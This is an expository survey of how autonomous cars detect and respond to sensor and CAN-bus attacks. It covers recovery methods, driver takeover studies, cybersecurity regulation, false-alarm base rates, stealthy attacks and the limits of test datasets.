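A car on a motorway has to respond to an alarm while it moves, with no technician there to unplug a suspicious adapter. Each possible response relies on some part of the car still working, so a wrong diagnosis can leave the car relying on the part that an attacker controls.

| Response | What the car must know | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
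| Ignore the suspect sensor | Which sensor is wrong | Other sensors that measure the same thing |
| Replace it with a software estimate | Which sensor is wrong and when the error began | A model of the car and a correct starting state |
| Correct the planned path | That the plan is wrong and the sensor data are right | Perception, and the route from the plan to the motors |
| Slow down and stop | Where it is safe to stop and who is behind | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane |
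| Hand over to a person | Whether someone is ready to drive | Pedals and steering wheel |

### Replacing a sensor with software

The car can ignore one sensor if others measure the same thing, but if an attacker falsifies every sensor of one kind, it needs substitute readings. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, compute them with the kind of state-space model that Choi's 2018 team used for control invariants. The model predicts the vehicle's state, and a program converts that state into "software sensor" readings. For example, the predicted altitude gives an air pressure for the barometer, and the change in predicted speed gives an acceleration.

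The program adds up the differences between each real sensor's readings and those of its software version over a short window, 0.575 seconds on one drone. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the vehicle enters recovery and uses the software reading instead of the real one. It is supposed to return to the real sensor once the sum has stayed below a lower threshold for a while. But the published algorithm resets the sum only outside recovery, so the sum could never fall during recovery. The working program presumably handles this differently.

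The team tested a real quadrotor, a real rover and four simulated vehicles, imitating the attacks with code inside the control software. With the chosen settings, the program missed no attacks in 20 missions and raised no false alarms in 20 others. Recovery lasted at least 10 seconds in light to moderate simulated wind. When the attack falsified all three gyroscopes on the quadrotor, recovery lasted only about 3 seconds, and the team had to add information from other sensors to extend it.

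Choi and colleagues consider 10 seconds enough for a handover, because earlier studies found that people take about 3 to 7 seconds to resume control of a highly automated vehicle. For a car, the accuracy of the recovery matters as much as its duration. The paper's example of a successful recovery allows an error of 3 metres, but a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has only 0.9 metres on either side. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a heading error of half a degree would carry it over the lane marking in about 3.4 seconds. A car that replaces its satellite position with an estimate therefore still needs its camera to follow the lane.

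The timing of the alarm also matters. As in the 2018 method, the model restarts from the real readings with each new window, so it also copies in any false reading still below the threshold. In one test, the attacker shifted a rover's longitude reading by 0.00001 degrees, at most 1.1 metres, while it drove straight. The rover drifted right without an alarm until a sharp turn, which the attacker had not foreseen, exposed the false position. The software sensor then stopped the drift but could not undo the error already built up.

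Replacing a correct sensor reading can also do harm. In the earlier example of a heavily loaded car, the gyroscope might correctly read close to 14 degrees per second in a bend where the model predicts 10.7. If the monitor treated this as an attack, the controller would receive 10.7, conclude that the car was turning too little, and steer further into the bend. Dash, Li and colleagues (2022) present a recovery system called *DeLorean* in *Replay based for Recovering Autonomous Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. It combines diagnosis with recovery, which is sensible because so much depends on choosing the right sensor.

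### Correcting the planned path

When the sensors are right but the plan is wrong, software can change the plan before the car carries it out. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for the driving program Apollo. Engineers write traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. One rule requires a car within 2 metres of a red light's stop line to slow below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds, unless it is turning right.

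REDriver calculates how far each planned path is from breaking a rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan peaks at 85, the margin is 5. If the margin falls below a threshold, REDriver finds the first point in the plan where this happens and computes which quantity, if changed, would raise the margin most.

In the paper's example, the plan puts the car 8.15 metres from a stop line after six seconds, with a red light due by the eighth second. The rule begins to apply at 2 metres, so the margin is 6.15 metres, which is 3.85 below the threshold of 10. REDriver divides this shortfall by a gradient of 0.5 and moves the six-second point back by 7.7 metres. The last point of the plan is still 0.75 metres beyond the stop line, so the car depends on further repairs as Apollo issues new plans.

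The team ran Apollo 100 times in a simulator at each of three junctions where it often broke the traffic-light law, and tried 13 thresholds. The table shows how many runs obeyed the law.

| Junction | Apollo 7.0 alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The highest threshold made REDriver too cautious. At the T-junction, it changed about 52% of Apollo's plans, compared with about 8% at a moderate threshold, and the results got worse. The checks were fast enough, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

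Sun and colleagues built REDriver to enforce traffic law and did not test it against attackers. They assume accurate sensor data, so a spoofed green light would lead REDriver to approve a plan that crosses on red. REDriver acts before the steering and braking requests reach the CAN bus, so it cannot undo a message forged there. It is therefore mostly useful against intrusions that alter the planner, and an attacker with access to the planner may be able to reach REDriver as well.

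### Two alarms on a motorway

Suppose a car leaves a tunnel at 30 m/s, its satellite position jumps thirty metres to the side, and the monitor raises an alarm although nobody is attacking. Ignoring the receiver does almost no harm, because lidar, camera and map still give the car's position. A software estimate could also replace the receiver's reading for a few seconds. REDriver would change nothing if the plan were legal.

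Stopping after a false alarm could cause a crash. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56 metres. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision, so a driver following at 30 metres would hit the car. Braking at 3 m/s² is gentler, but it takes 10 seconds and 150 metres and leaves the car standing in traffic. If the car hands control to a person instead, it travels 90 to 210 metres in the 3 to 7 seconds before that person takes over, and the person then has to drive a car that was working properly.

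In a second case the attack is real. A lorry ahead slows down and the car's software requests braking, but a compromised ECU follows each request with a forged one that cancels it. Neither software sensors nor correcting the plan helps, because the speed readings are correct and the plan already includes braking. The car should stop, but its usual way of stopping depends on the bus that the attacker controls.

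The car needs a way to slow down that does not use that bus. Depending on the design, this might be drag from the electric motor, the parking brake or the driver's pedal. A pedal with a hydraulic connection to the brakes would still work, but an electronic pedal might send its signal over the same bus. If the car could only coast, at a deceleration of perhaps 0.5 m/s², it would need a minute and 900 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Engineers have to establish during design which controls work without the bus, because the car cannot work this out in the seconds after the alarm.

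Discarding every suspicious braking message would also be dangerous, because genuine emergency braking is rare and abrupt, and a monitor may mistake it for an attack. A cautious rule might be to obey an unexplained braking request if any independent sensor detects an obstacle, and otherwise to limit how hard the car brakes.

### Blending the driving model's command with a safer one

RAIL, the system in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in January 2026, avoids an all-or-nothing response. It combines three warning signs into one risk score:

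risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3*c*)(1 − 0.4*t*)(1 − 0.3*l*)

Here *c* measures the difference between the planned curve and the one the car actually drives, *t* is high when a collision is close, and *l* measures how unusual the lidar readings are. Each lies between 0 and 1. If *c* is 0.8, *t* is 0.2 and *l* is 0.1, the risk is 0.32, just above the threshold of 0.3. With these weights, only an imminent collision can push the score past 0.3 by itself, although the paper describes a single strong anomaly as enough to raise the score.

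Above the threshold, RAIL chooses a protective adjustment, such as a speed cap, extra braking or a limit on steering, and mixes the adjusted command with the driving model's own. For example, if the protective command has a weight of 0.6, a steering command of 0.2 from the driving model and a protective command of −0.1 combine to give 0.02. RAIL learns which adjustment to choose based on whether a human had to take over soon afterwards, and a person can override it at any time.

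The researchers tested RAIL in the MetaDrive simulator. One attack biased the steering or acceleration command by up to half its full range for 5 seconds in every 30. The other added a ghost obstacle 4 metres ahead of the car to the lidar data. The table compares RAIL with HAIM and HACO, two earlier systems that learn from human interventions.

| Attack | System | Drives completed safely | Drives with a human takeover | Drives in which the attack succeeded |
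|---|---|---|---|---|
| False commands | RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False commands | HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands | HACO | 58% | 90% | 75% |
| Ghost obstacle | RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |
| Ghost obstacle | HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| Ghost obstacle | HACO | 74% | 24% | 29% |

RAIL needed far fewer takeovers, but a third of its drives with false commands still ended in a collision or off the road. The figures for HAIM and HACO cannot describe the same drives under the paper's definitions. A drive counts as safe if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and an attack succeeds if the drive ends in a collision or off the road, so the two shares cannot total more than 100%, but for HACO they add up to 133%.

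The attacks favoured RAIL because the false commands entered before its safety layer, which could therefore correct them. Forged messages on a real CAN bus would normally enter after that layer, as in the braking example. The attacks also placed a ghost 4 metres away, which is closer than attackers can readily manage against a modern lidar, according to the sensor-attack survey by Zhang and colleagues.

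RAIL's cars averaged 22.8 km/h in normal simulated driving, so the results provide little evidence about motorway driving. RAIL completed 41% of drives successfully in the CARLA simulator, where the team tested it only without attacks. The researchers leave tests of workload, and of whether people understand the system, to future work.

### Switching to a backup

In an April 2026 chapter, Tsai and colleagues describe a design that keeps a verified backup of the perception software and switches to it when a check fails. The design also periodically changes the software and communication channels to make the car harder to predict. Their experiments cover only part of the design.

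Researchers altered the files or settings of the object detector on a model car with a Jetson computer while the car was driving. A program checked the files' hashes and, whenever the files had changed, switched to the backup and restored the originals. It detected all the changes at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s. In one run, it detected a change 0.030 seconds after the change began and restored the files within another 0.002 seconds. In another run, at 0.33 m/s, the car stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds after the attack.

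The 0.030-second delay may be due to lucky timing, since the attack in the quick run began at exactly 25.00 seconds, possibly just as a check was due. The team used update intervals of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. If the program computes a new hash only that often, an attack that begins just after a check stays hidden until the next one. With a 5-second interval, the average delay would be 2.5 seconds, or 75 metres at motorway speed.

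According to the chapter's conclusion, the design also thwarts attacks that blind the depth camera. But the experiments measured only how well a classifier detected the blinding, and the team reports no test in which the car switched to a backup and kept driving. Restoring files would not help while a laser is still blinding the camera.

### A driver with seconds to act

An alert should tell the driver what to do before explaining why. For the forged steering requests, "Hold the wheel firmly and brake gently" is more useful than the name of a CAN message. The alert should also tell the driver whether the car can still drive itself, and an experiment with simulated ransomware suggests why.

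Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, had 38 people ride in a simulated automated car while they did another task. The car had two failures. In one, the turn signals silently vanished from the displays, and in the other, a ransomware message appeared. Nobody asked the participants to take over, but they could. More of them took over and stopped their other task after the ransomware message than after the silent failure. In both cases, those who took over kept the car in its lane less well than the automation had, but held a steadier speed.

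The explicit message got people's attention, but it was about a problem with the screens, and taking over made the steering worse. The experiment does not show which feature of the message caused the response, since a ransom demand is both more alarming and more informative than missing turn signals. *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes* questioned 37 participants after a similar ransomware message, and they described how they interpreted it and what they expected it to do to the automated driving system. Drivers may guess at both if the message does not explain them.

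A driver may not take over safely even after a clear request. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants who were doing something else reacted more slowly when the car required them to take over, while those with experience of such transitions were less likely to react dangerously late. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites studies in which the quality of a takeover depended on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation as well as reaction time.

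A car can hand over control gradually by sharing it with the driver for a few moments. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator and found safer takeovers overall. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, shared control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. Shared control has another drawback during an intrusion, because the part of the control that stays with the car may be under attack.

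Explanations can also affect how much people rely on the car. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (undated) tested 30 participants, with an average age of 24.6, and found that their behaviour showed more trust in agents that were reliable and transparent. More trust helps if the car is right, but after a missed attack it could delay a necessary takeover by the driver.

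Robotaxi passengers usually cannot take over. They need to know what the car is doing, whether to stay inside and how to reach someone. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Bryans and colleagues exposed 50 people to a passive and an active attack in a simulated robotaxi. They note that few experiments had studied such incidents. None of these studies tested an explanation that a monitor had produced from a real alarm.

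### A remote operator and a fleet analyst

If the car has already stopped safely, a remote operator, who supervises driverless cars from a control room, may have a minute or more to respond. A useful report would read, "Stopped on the hard shoulder. Satellite position ignored since 14:02. Camera, lidar and wheel sensors agree. Brakes respond normally." The operator can then decide whether the car should stay where it is, continue to a safer place or wait for a technician.

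The car reports to its operator and receives commands over a wireless link, which may be how the attacker got in. Its reports should therefore show which readings come from parts of the car that the monitor has marked as untrusted. The car should also accept only authenticated commands, preferably from a short list such as "stay" or "drive to this stopping place", because remote steering would give an attacker who captured the link far more power.

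A fleet security analyst has hours to investigate and can use details that would only distract a driver: the raw messages before and after the alarm, the software versions, the hash results, the monitor's scores and the car's response. The analyst can also compare cars to find patterns that no single car can see. If hundreds of cars report a thirty-metre jump in position at the same tunnel exit for months, the tunnel is the likely cause. If the jumps occur anywhere but only in cars with the latest update, a software fault or tampering is more likely. A cluster that appears on one road for an afternoon and then moves would point to a spoofer.

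### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 deals mainly with the analyst's side of the problem. It makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, which a vehicle model needs before it can go on sale in countries that apply the regulation. In the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system with processes to monitor, detect and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities. The monitoring must continue after customers have registered their cars, and it must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy.

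For each vehicle type, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to take measures to detect and prevent attacks, support its own monitoring, and provide data for the forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the management system.

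ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how a company can organise this work. The company collects information about threats, decides which items count as security events, checks whether they reveal a weakness in its products, and manages any vulnerability it finds. It also needs a response plan for each incident, covering remedies, communication, responsibilities and the criteria for closing the case. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers often use it to support their case for approval under Regulation No. 155.

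Neither text sets a minimum recall, a maximum false alarm rate or a time limit for the car's response, or specifies what a driver should be told about a suspected attack. A manufacturer could do part of the required monitoring on its own servers, which would help the analyst but might come too late for the car in the braking example.

Newer national rules add to these duties. China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, also requires a management system and adds technical requirements and test methods for the vehicle itself. A US Commerce Department rule took effect in March 2025. From model year 2027, it bars connected cars that contain certain communication or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The rule may keep out some altered code, but it does not require the car to detect an attack.

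## False alarms, missed attacks and the limits of testing

Since the rules set no maximum false alarm rate, each manufacturer has to choose one. The ThirdEye team accepted a rate of 5%. A monitor that judges a drive in one-second windows makes 3,600 judgements an hour, so at that rate it would raise 180 false alarms an hour. One false alarm in 1,000 hours would mean one in 3.6 million windows. A private driver who spends 300 hours a year on the road would then get a false alarm about every three years, and a robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day would get one every 50 days.

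### Few attacks, many alarms

Even at that rate most alarms would be wrong, because attacks are probably much rarer still. Suppose an attacker strikes a given car once in a million hours of driving, and the monitor catches 99% of attacks. In a million hours it raises 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 correct ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is an attack. In general, precision is

*aR* / (*aR* + *f*)

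where *a* is the number of attacks per hour, *R* is the recall and *f* is the number of false alarms per hour. The attack rate here is a guess, so the table also shows a rate 100 times higher.

| False alarms | Correct alarms if attacks come once in a million hours | Correct alarms if attacks come once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 180 per hour | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1 per hour | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
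| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 per million hours | 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |

Raising recall improves the share of alarms that are real attacks much less than cutting false alarms does. In the third row, raising recall from 50% to 99% improves the share from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, while cutting false alarms by a factor of 1,000 improves it to 1 in 2.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer networks. It assumed an office with a few tens of workstations that log a million records a day, and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000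 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. With the same false alarm rate and a recall of 70%, the share falls to 58%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most 2% of the alarms are correct.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors all had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, although those figures came from only one study. Some other detectors came close to the requirement. He warns that his probabilities are subjective and that he treats all intrusions alike, and adds that nobody has proved the requirement unreachable.

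A car is likely to face far fewer attempted intrusions than the two a day that Axelsson assumes for his office, so the rarity of attacks is a bigger problem on the road. He also assumes that one security officer, who has other duties, reads every alarm. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. False alarms do not affect a car's software in this way, although its driver might lose faith in the system.

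One way to reduce false alarms is to require that a deviation persist. If a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate alerts only after three suspicious windows in a row, and errors in neighbouring windows are independent, the 180 false alarms an hour fall to about one every two hours. The actual reduction would be smaller because real errors are not independent. A car with a full boot, for example, deviates from its physics model throughout every bend.

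A system can also combine the alarm with evidence from a separate source. If the odds after an alarm are 1 to 1,000 in favour of an attack, a second observation that is 100 times more likely during an attack than without one raises them to 1 to 10. A third observation of the same strength raises them to 10 to 1. An unusually strong satellite signal and a failed hash check might count as separate evidence, but two monitors that both read the satellite receiver would not.

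A car can also act on an alarm that is probably false if a needless response would do little harm. If the odds of a real attack are 1 to 1,000, responding is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than 1,000 times the harm of a needless response. Ignoring the satellite receiver for a few seconds could meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway would not.

If the monitor is meant to catch faults as well as attacks, and a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, the right-hand column of the table applies and one alarm in 11 is correct. Attacks could also become common for an afternoon if a single campaign exploited a software flaw shared by thousands of cars. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would produce about 100 false alarms a day. A few analysts could examine that many reports and notice a sudden cluster.

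Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a rate, because what a rate means depends on how often the monitor makes a judgement. Cho and Shin's clock monitor, for example, makes a judgement every 0.4 seconds for a message sent every 20 milliseconds. If its reported false alarm rate of 0.055% applies to each judgement, that message alone would cause about five false alarms an hour. If the rate applies to one-second windows, it would cause about two.

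### What stays below the threshold

A designer can also reduce false alarms by tolerating larger errors, but the monitor will then miss larger attacks. Abdo and colleagues point out that a monitor that predicts the car's motion poorly needs this larger tolerance.

The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s, and its cumulative-sum test ignores yaw-rate errors up to an allowance of 1 degree per second. Leaving noise aside, a steady error of 0.9 degrees per second never raises an alarm. If the car relied on its gyroscope alone, after ten seconds its heading would be wrong by 9 degrees and its position by about 12 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other allowances, with a steady error of 90% of the allowance each time. The last column is again based on a gap of 0.9 metres between the car and each lane marking.

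| Allowance (degrees per second) | Steady error (degrees per second) | Sideways error after 10 seconds | Time until the car crosses the lane marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.9 m | 3.9 s |
| 1 | 0.9 | 11.8 m | 2.8 s |
| 4 | 3.6 | 46 m | 1.4 s |

Halving the allowance from 1 to 0.5 gains only about one second before the car leaves its lane, because the sideways error grows with the square of the time. Noise improves detection slightly. If the gyroscope's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree per second, as in the earlier example, a steady error of 0.9 raises the average absolute residual to about 1.1. The score then rises slowly and reaches the threshold of 10 after roughly ten seconds, long after the car would have left its lane.

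These figures describe the worst case for a designer, and a car seldom relies on a gyroscope alone. A camera that measures the distance to the lane marking may be wrong by 10 or 20 centimetres, but its error does not grow with time. Checking the position against such a reference every second would expose the drift while it is still small. The car has to give the reference enough weight, though. False satellite signals misled a production-grade localiser even though it also had correct lidar data.

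Quinonez and colleagues explain why a better model cannot prevent every missed attack. A vehicle with a perfect model of its motion could drive without sensors. Real models are imperfect, so a monitor has to tolerate at least their prediction errors. An attack that stays within the tolerated range, called a stealthy attack, goes undetected.

Urbina and colleagues judge how well a monitor withstands stealthy attacks by how much harm an undetected attack could do. The detection rate cannot measure this, because a stealthy attack by definition raises no alarm, so the rate is 0% for every monitor. The usual curve of recall against false alarms is also unsuitable, because researchers compute it by launching the same attacks at every threshold, whereas a capable attacker would adapt to the threshold. Urbina and colleagues instead choose a quantity whose error is dangerous, such as the level of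 water in a tank. For each threshold, they calculate the greatest error per minute that false readings could cause without an alarm. They then run the monitor with the same threshold on attack-free data and count the false alarms. Of two monitors with the same time between false alarms, the better one permits less harm.

They tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. In their first experiments, a simple linear model of the water's acidity, combined with a test that accumulates residuals, detected every attack. They then calculated that, in the worst case, undetected false readings could drive the pH below 5, at which the water damages filters and pipes, in less than three minutes, even with a more elaborate linear model. With the most detailed nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. No model prevented the damage indefinitely, but the most detailed one gave the operators more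 time, which a table of detection rates would not have shown.

In another part of the plant, a tank could overflow. A test that checked one reading at a time prevented this only with a very small threshold, which caused many false alarms. The accumulating test prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate may suit a plant with operators on duty, but it is far too high for a car.

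Quinonez and colleagues calculated worst cases for a drone. With their version of the 2018 control-invariant monitor, 20 seconds of false altitude readings made the drone crash without an alarm. With SAVIOR, the altitude changed slowly, and the drone returned to its target height when the false readings stopped. SAVIOR also allowed smaller deviations when the gyroscope or satellite receiver gave false readings. These results are better evidence than SAVIOR's detection rates, which depend on how crude the attacks were. But the team calculated no worst case for its model car, so the results don't show how far SAVIOR would let a car drift.

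Even the calculated worst case is partly an estimate. Urbina and colleagues' method maximises the harm at each step, which need not maximise it over a whole attack, so it can understate the worst case. It can also overstate the harm from real attacks, because it assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold. Few real attackers would have that, so the result is more useful as a design limit than as a forecast.

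Urbina and colleagues found that the choice of control algorithm also changed how much an undetected attack could achieve, and that attacks on motors and valves were harder to keep undetected than false sensor readings. For a car, this suggests calculating the worst case for the monitor and the steering controller together. A worst case of 12 metres would mean that the yaw-rate check needs a second check alongside it, whereas at 20 centimetres the car can stay in its lane and the remaining attacks matter much less.

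### When the car and its monitor fail together

Both previous calculations assume that the monitor works properly and that the attacker does not fully control the data it receives. A monitor that reads the same false data as the driving software may miss the attack, as RAIDS would if someone projected false lane lines onto the road.

Suppose 10% of attacks affect both the car and its monitor, and the monitor misses all of these, plus 1% of the other attacks, which leave its inputs and computer untouched. It then misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%, of all attacks. Cutting the 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total only to 10.1%. Moving the monitor to a separate sensor, so that only 2% of attacks affect both, would reduce it to about 3% with the same algorithm.

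A monitor that reads the same sensor as the steering software can detect changes that conflict with the car's motion, but not a false scene that fits it. In SAVIOR's test with a false camera image, the monitor read the same line position as the steering software and still raised an alarm, because no car could have moved sideways so suddenly. Quinonez and colleagues excluded attacks on all sensors and motors at once, since the monitor needs at least one uncompromised combination of a sensor and a motor to reveal a conflict.

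A shared computer is a more serious weakness, because an attacker who controls it can change the monitor as well as its data. In SAVIOR's model car, the monitor is one of several programs on the same computer, and the others have to act on its warnings. The team considered this adequate against attackers outside the vehicle, but wrote that to protect against compromised software, the monitor would have to read every sensor directly and be the only program allowed to command the motors. Abdo and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot reach or bypass their monitor, and suggest that a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, could ensure this. These assumptions are not unreasonable, but both teams left the protection for carmakers to build and did not test it.

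Before any test, a carmaker could look for these weaknesses by listing everything the driving software needs and everything the monitor needs, including sensors, computers, power supplies, networks, clocks and update servers. One attack or fault affecting an item on both lists can disable both systems. The update server is easy to overlook, but two programs on separate computers still fail together if the same compromised supplier delivers both.

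A monitor with its own sensors is likely to raise more false alarms in normal driving. For example, a separate radar will sometimes detect a metal drain cover that the camera correctly ignores. The extra hardware can also break. Axelsson expected attackers to attack detectors as they became more common, and a monitor that can stop the car is an obvious target. An attacker who cannot steer the car might still be able to trigger its monitor's alarms. This is another reason to reserve the most drastic responses for independently confirmed alarms.

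### How realistic the tests are

Tests would reveal some of these limits, but every kind of test misses something. Of the three kinds Urbina and colleagues rate for industrial plants, data from a plant in operation are the best for counting false alarms and the worst for measuring the harm an attack can do, because nobody may attack a working plant. A simulation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and a small physical plant is in between on both counts. The same trade-off applies to cars, with a few more stages of testing between the simulator and the road.

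| Kind of test | What it shows | What it leaves out | Examples in earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives with attacks added by rule | Whether a monitor detects simple forgeries | The car's reaction, and any forgery outside the rule | RAIDS |
| Recorded attacks on a real car on a test stand | Real messages and the car's mechanical response | Road, traffic and a route | ROAD |
| Simulator | The car's reaction, including crashes | Real noise, and so realistic false alarms | ThirdEye, TRAP |
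| Model car | Real sensors and real motion | Passengers, motorway speed, ice and worn tyres | SAVIOR, AVMON |
| Recorded attacks on a moving full-size car | Real driving and the effect of each attack | Attacks too dangerous to try | None |
| Silent monitor on cars in service | False alarms over thousands of hours | Attacks, unless one happens by chance | None |

SAVIOR's drone never met much wind outdoors, so the team used a simulator to measure how gusts affect false alarms. Urbina and colleagues consider simulation the least suitable kind of test for counting false alarms, and it can make the test too easy for the monitor. The SAVIOR team also falsified the sensor readings in software, which can make the test too hard, because it gives the attacker perfect control of the readings. An attacker who uses sound or radio waves would rarely have that control.

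The choice of data set can determine the result of a test on the CAN bus. Tian and Wang compare six public sets. In the widely used Car-Hacking set, three of the four attack types each target one identifier with one data pattern at a fixed frequency. CICIoV2024 has no timestamps, so it cannot be used to test a timing monitor. By their count, only CAN-MIRGU, published in 2024, includes replay, masquerade and suspension attacks. Its makers recorded it on cars in normal use on public roads and noted the physical effect of each attack.

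*ATHENA* reports further defects in the datasets. OTIDS does not label forged messages, and Car-Hacking has gaps between messages that do not match how a car behaves. Researchers also disagree about whether ROAD, the set recorded on a test stand, has labels. Tian and Wang reject it because they say it has none, while *CANMentor* uses it with labels for every attack type except accelerator attacks, whose labels are not public.

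Researchers still test new detectors on the older datasets. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) tests a detector on Car-Hacking and then on the Survival Analysis set to show that it works more generally. But the flooding attacks in both sets send the same identifier, zero, and the paper describes the second set's "malfunction" attacks as similar to the first set's spoofing attacks. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can handle other cars, but gives little evidence that it can detect other kinds of attack.

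Results tend to drop when both the car and the attack are new. Tian and Wang's classifier scored well on CAN-MIRGU but much worse on can-train-and-test, a 2023 dataset with vehicles and attacks missing from the training data. Another detector they review was 99.9% accurate on Car-Hacking but lost accuracy on the unseen parts of can-train-and-test. Its developers mainly blamed the small number of attack messages in those parts, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the new cars and attacks.

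Test data also contain a far higher share of attacks than real driving does. ROAD has about 3 hours of normal driving and about 30 minutes of attack recordings. If every second of those 30 minutes counts as an attack, a monitor with a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% per second has a precision of 77% on this set. If there were a single one-minute attack in a million hours on the road, only about one in three million of the seconds the same monitor flagged would belong to an attack.

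Short recordings cannot establish a low false alarm rate either. If a monitor raises no false alarm in *T* hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour, with 95% confidence, so three hours without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of one an hour. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without any. A research group can hardly collect that much, but a manufacturer could do so in three days by installing the monitor, with its alarms switched off, in 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day and counting the alarms it would have raised. Three days in one city would cover little weather, though, so the cars would have to run through a winter for the result to be useful.

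Examples of attacks are harder to obtain because the most informative attacks are dangerous. Urbina and colleagues could not switch their pumps on and off rapidly without damaging them, so they simulated those attacks. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* describes tests with equipment connected to a bus with three ECUs, where each intrusion ran for 10 seconds. One test injected a query about the car's speed because those messages could not harm the vehicle.

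The same survey left out attacks aimed at one kind of defence, such as those that disturb the voltage on the wires to mislead monitors that rely on it. This is sensible in a comparison, because such an attack would put one monitor at a disadvantage and be irrelevant to the rest. But a real attacker can use these attacks, so a monitor can do well in the comparison and still be weak against someone who has studied it. Comparisons on shared data need a separate test in which the attacker knows the monitor, as in the worst-case calculations above.

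A test can also make a detector look better than it is if the harmless activity never changes. Axelsson describes an evaluation of older network detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the organisers introduced new attacks after the detectors had been set up. Detection rates fell sharply, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same, so the test did not show how the detectors responded to unfamiliar but innocent activity. He could not check because export rules prevented him from getting the data. A test that exposed a car monitor to new attacks only on familiar roads would have the same weakness.

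In 2021, Akowuah and Kong named the lack of data sets, shared test vehicles and measures of performance as the main obstacles to research on physical checks. CAN-MIRGU is progress on data sets. A sensible programme would now combine months of silent running to measure false alarms, simulation to find the greatest undetected harm, and a few attacks on a closed track to check that the simulated car reacts as the real one does. Such a combination was feasible for Urbina and colleagues, who used the small plant, simulations and more than 200 gigabytes of network data from a large water facility in the United States.

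### Attacks outside the laboratory

Records of real attacks could replace the guessed attack rate, but the cases Quinonez and colleagues cite do not involve cars. More than 24 ships in the Black Sea received false satellite positions, which experts attributed to anti-drone defences. A foreign state may have used spoofing to capture a US military drone, but this is disputed.

The ships were probably bystanders. A transmitter meant to confuse drones affects every receiver in range, so a car may also receive spoofed signals when nobody is attacking it. Near such a transmitter, false positions could be common for months, while a car elsewhere might never receive one. A single attack rate for all roads is therefore a poor basis for interpreting an alarm, and a monitor could take the car's region into account.

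Deliberate interference with self-driving cars can also be much simpler than the attacks that researchers study. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The sensor readings were accurate, the messages on the bus were genuine, and the cars stayed still as programmed. A monitor that looks for contradictions would have found none, although a bystander would have understood the situation at once.

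Any count of attacks will also miss those that raised no alarm. If cars save detailed data only around alarms, an attack below the alarm threshold leaves none for analysts to examine later. Saving random stretches of ordinary driving as well would use some storage and raise privacy questions, but it would let analysts search old drives when they learn of a new attack.
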